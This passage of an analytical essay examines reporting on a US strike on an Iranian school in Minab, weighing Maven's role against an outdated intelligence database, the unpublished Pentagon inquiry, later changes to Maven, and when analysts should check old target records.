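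Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. An internet search would have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But this argument holds only for a system that searches the internet or compares recent images. A system that took the site's label from MIDB would have repeated the error, as the AI checker did in the invented example of the shared database. Albergotti is describing what AI could have done, which isn't evidence of what Maven did.

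In September, Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that those officials named overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. The headline overstates this, since the Pentagon itself has published no finding. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target.

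These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have taken an old site from an old list, ranked it and shown it to reviewers who assumed that the software had already checked it. The false label would then have come from people and a neglected database, and misplaced trust in Maven would have helped it go uncorrected. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is also compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a person can approve a machine's recommendation.

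The two sides disagree mainly about whether reviewers would have examined the site more closely without Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not establish that the school was among them. An investigator would need Maven's log for this site. It should show which records the system used, whether the reviewer saw the update warning, and how long the entry was open before somebody approved it. Until that log is public, it is reasonable to accept that outdated data caused the wrong label, which both sides believe, and to question any precise claim about AI's share of the blame.

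### The unpublished inquiry

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary investigation had reached the same conclusion. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting gave a similar account to The Washington Post (2026). The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

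The damage assessment normally then moves to a third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for such a notable strike. One of them linked the lack of an order to an earlier DIA assessment that had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and angered the White House. A US official instead told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disputed that.

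A general from outside CENTCOM led the independent investigation and submitted findings in April, but CENTCOM kept them. The same US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to demand an unclassified account, and lawmakers repeated the demand on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Trump told Fox News that he did not think a conclusive report was possible. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

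Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CENTCOM kept the results secret even within the military, letting only a handful of officers see them. Sources told Cohen that the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran to avoid mistakes. If the records for other fixed targets were equally old, the people approving strikes on them needed to know in March how this one had gone wrong.

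### What changed in Maven, and what did not

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

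These changes should help with a building like the one in Minab, because the analyst would see a flag when a public listing for a school conflicted with a database entry for a naval facility. But Maven can flag conflicts only between sources it can read, and the reports of the changes do not mention whether anyone has connected the tool that held the 2019 note. If that tool remains separate, analysts could also miss a similar change recorded there for another site, unless public information happened to reveal it.

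A flag also has to change someone's decision. Before the strike, commanders bypassed warnings that Iranian records were out of date. A specific message, such as "business listing: elementary school", is harder to dismiss than a general one attached to many records. But reviewers in a hurry may still click through the flags if most are false alarms. CENTCOM could measure this by planting errors, such as schools or clinics still listed as the military sites they used to be. No results of such a test appear to be public.

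Another weakness of public information is that an adversary can edit it. Iran could list a barracks as a school on an online map. An analyst who finds such a listing should therefore question the target and look for a recent image, but should not remove the target from the target list because of the listing alone.

Maven's most important limit is that it cannot correct the authoritative databases. When an analyst blocks a flagged strike, the false entry remains there for planners who work outside Maven until someone at the DIA changes it. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own. That keeps people in charge of strikes, but a site Maven has flagged stays on the list until a person acts.

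### Where each step would have led

Enough is publicly known about this case to test the procedure for tracing, checking and blocking an assessment. The table assumes that an analyst had the target file and its warnings but, like the commanders, could not see the 2019 note.

| Step | What she would have found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited source | A database entry that matches the target's label | Accept: the step fails |
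| Date the observation | Imagery about seven years old and a warning to update it | Question |
| List what nobody has consulted | Possibly no recent image and no public listing | Question |
| Weigh conflicting reports | No conflict, because the note is in another tool | Accept: the step fails |
| Ask an AI checker that uses MIDB | A match | Accept: the step fails |
| Study a recent image before reading the label | A fence, a separate entrance, people playing | Question, then block |
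| Apply the default for a planned strike | A warning that nobody has resolved | Block |

Each step that fails either compares the entry with itself or does not compare it with anything. Repeating these steps would not have helped, which may be why several reviews left the entry unchanged.

Checking the date of the observation is the easiest step that works. It takes a minute, and the analyst doesn't need to suspect that the building is a school. An analyst who questions the target then has to name a check, and the natural one is a current image. The December 2025 image showed people playing in the yard. That would have justified a search for the building's use, and the business listing would have shown that it was a school. If anyone had identified it as a school, the law would have required taking the site off the target list, and military experts told Albergotti that this would have happened.

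Weighing the note against the database would have been the most direct way to reach the same answer, as in the invented barracks case, but only for someone who could see the note. The failure came seven years earlier, in 2019. If the analyst had sent the correction to a named owner of the MIDB entry then, the entry might have been right long before the war. Nothing public suggests that the analyst had a way to do this.

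### What was knowable on 27 February

The reviewers were looking at a long list, and nothing marked this building as the one that mattered. The signs that seem obvious now that we know it was a school were ambiguous then. Military bases also put fences around housing, clinics and stores, and a play area could belong to officers' families. It would be unfair to blame a tired analyst heavily for seeing a fence and not thinking of a school.

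The warning about old records is different, because its meaning did not depend on the outcome. It implied that some of the commanders' information was probably wrong, but did not identify which. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 200 old entries for fixed sites is wrong, so each is 99.5 percent likely to be right. The losses used earlier for a strike, 100 for a mistake and 1 for a perfect check, put the threshold for accepting at 99 percent. The rule therefore fails on these figures, because the analyst would have accepted the school as a target without checking it.

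It fails because a loss of 100 is too low for a mistake that might mean striking a full school. If one in ten wrong entries conceals a crowded civilian building, with a loss of 10,000, and the loss from each of the others is still 100, the average loss from a mistake is 1,090. The acceptance threshold rises to about 99.9 percent. The average loss from accepting an old entry is then 5.45, compared with 1 for checking it. The analyst should question every such entry, even though the great majority will turn out to be correct.

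That would have been a lot of work, but probably not impossible. If each check took half an hour, again an invented figure, 1,000 fixed sites would take 500 hours, or half a week for 25 analysts. If time ran out, commanders could have left the unchecked sites for a later day. A naval base cannot move, but its crews and equipment can, so waiting would have been some military disadvantage.

The Minab strike alone cannot establish how often old database entries are wrong. Other targets struck that week may have had the same warnings and still been what the database listed. The DIA could estimate the error rate by randomly selecting 300 fixed sites whose records carried the warning and comparing each record with an image taken just before the war. If none of the sites had changed use, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent. If ten had, commanders who bypassed the warnings were accepting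 a risk of about one in 30 that a building was no longer what the database listed.
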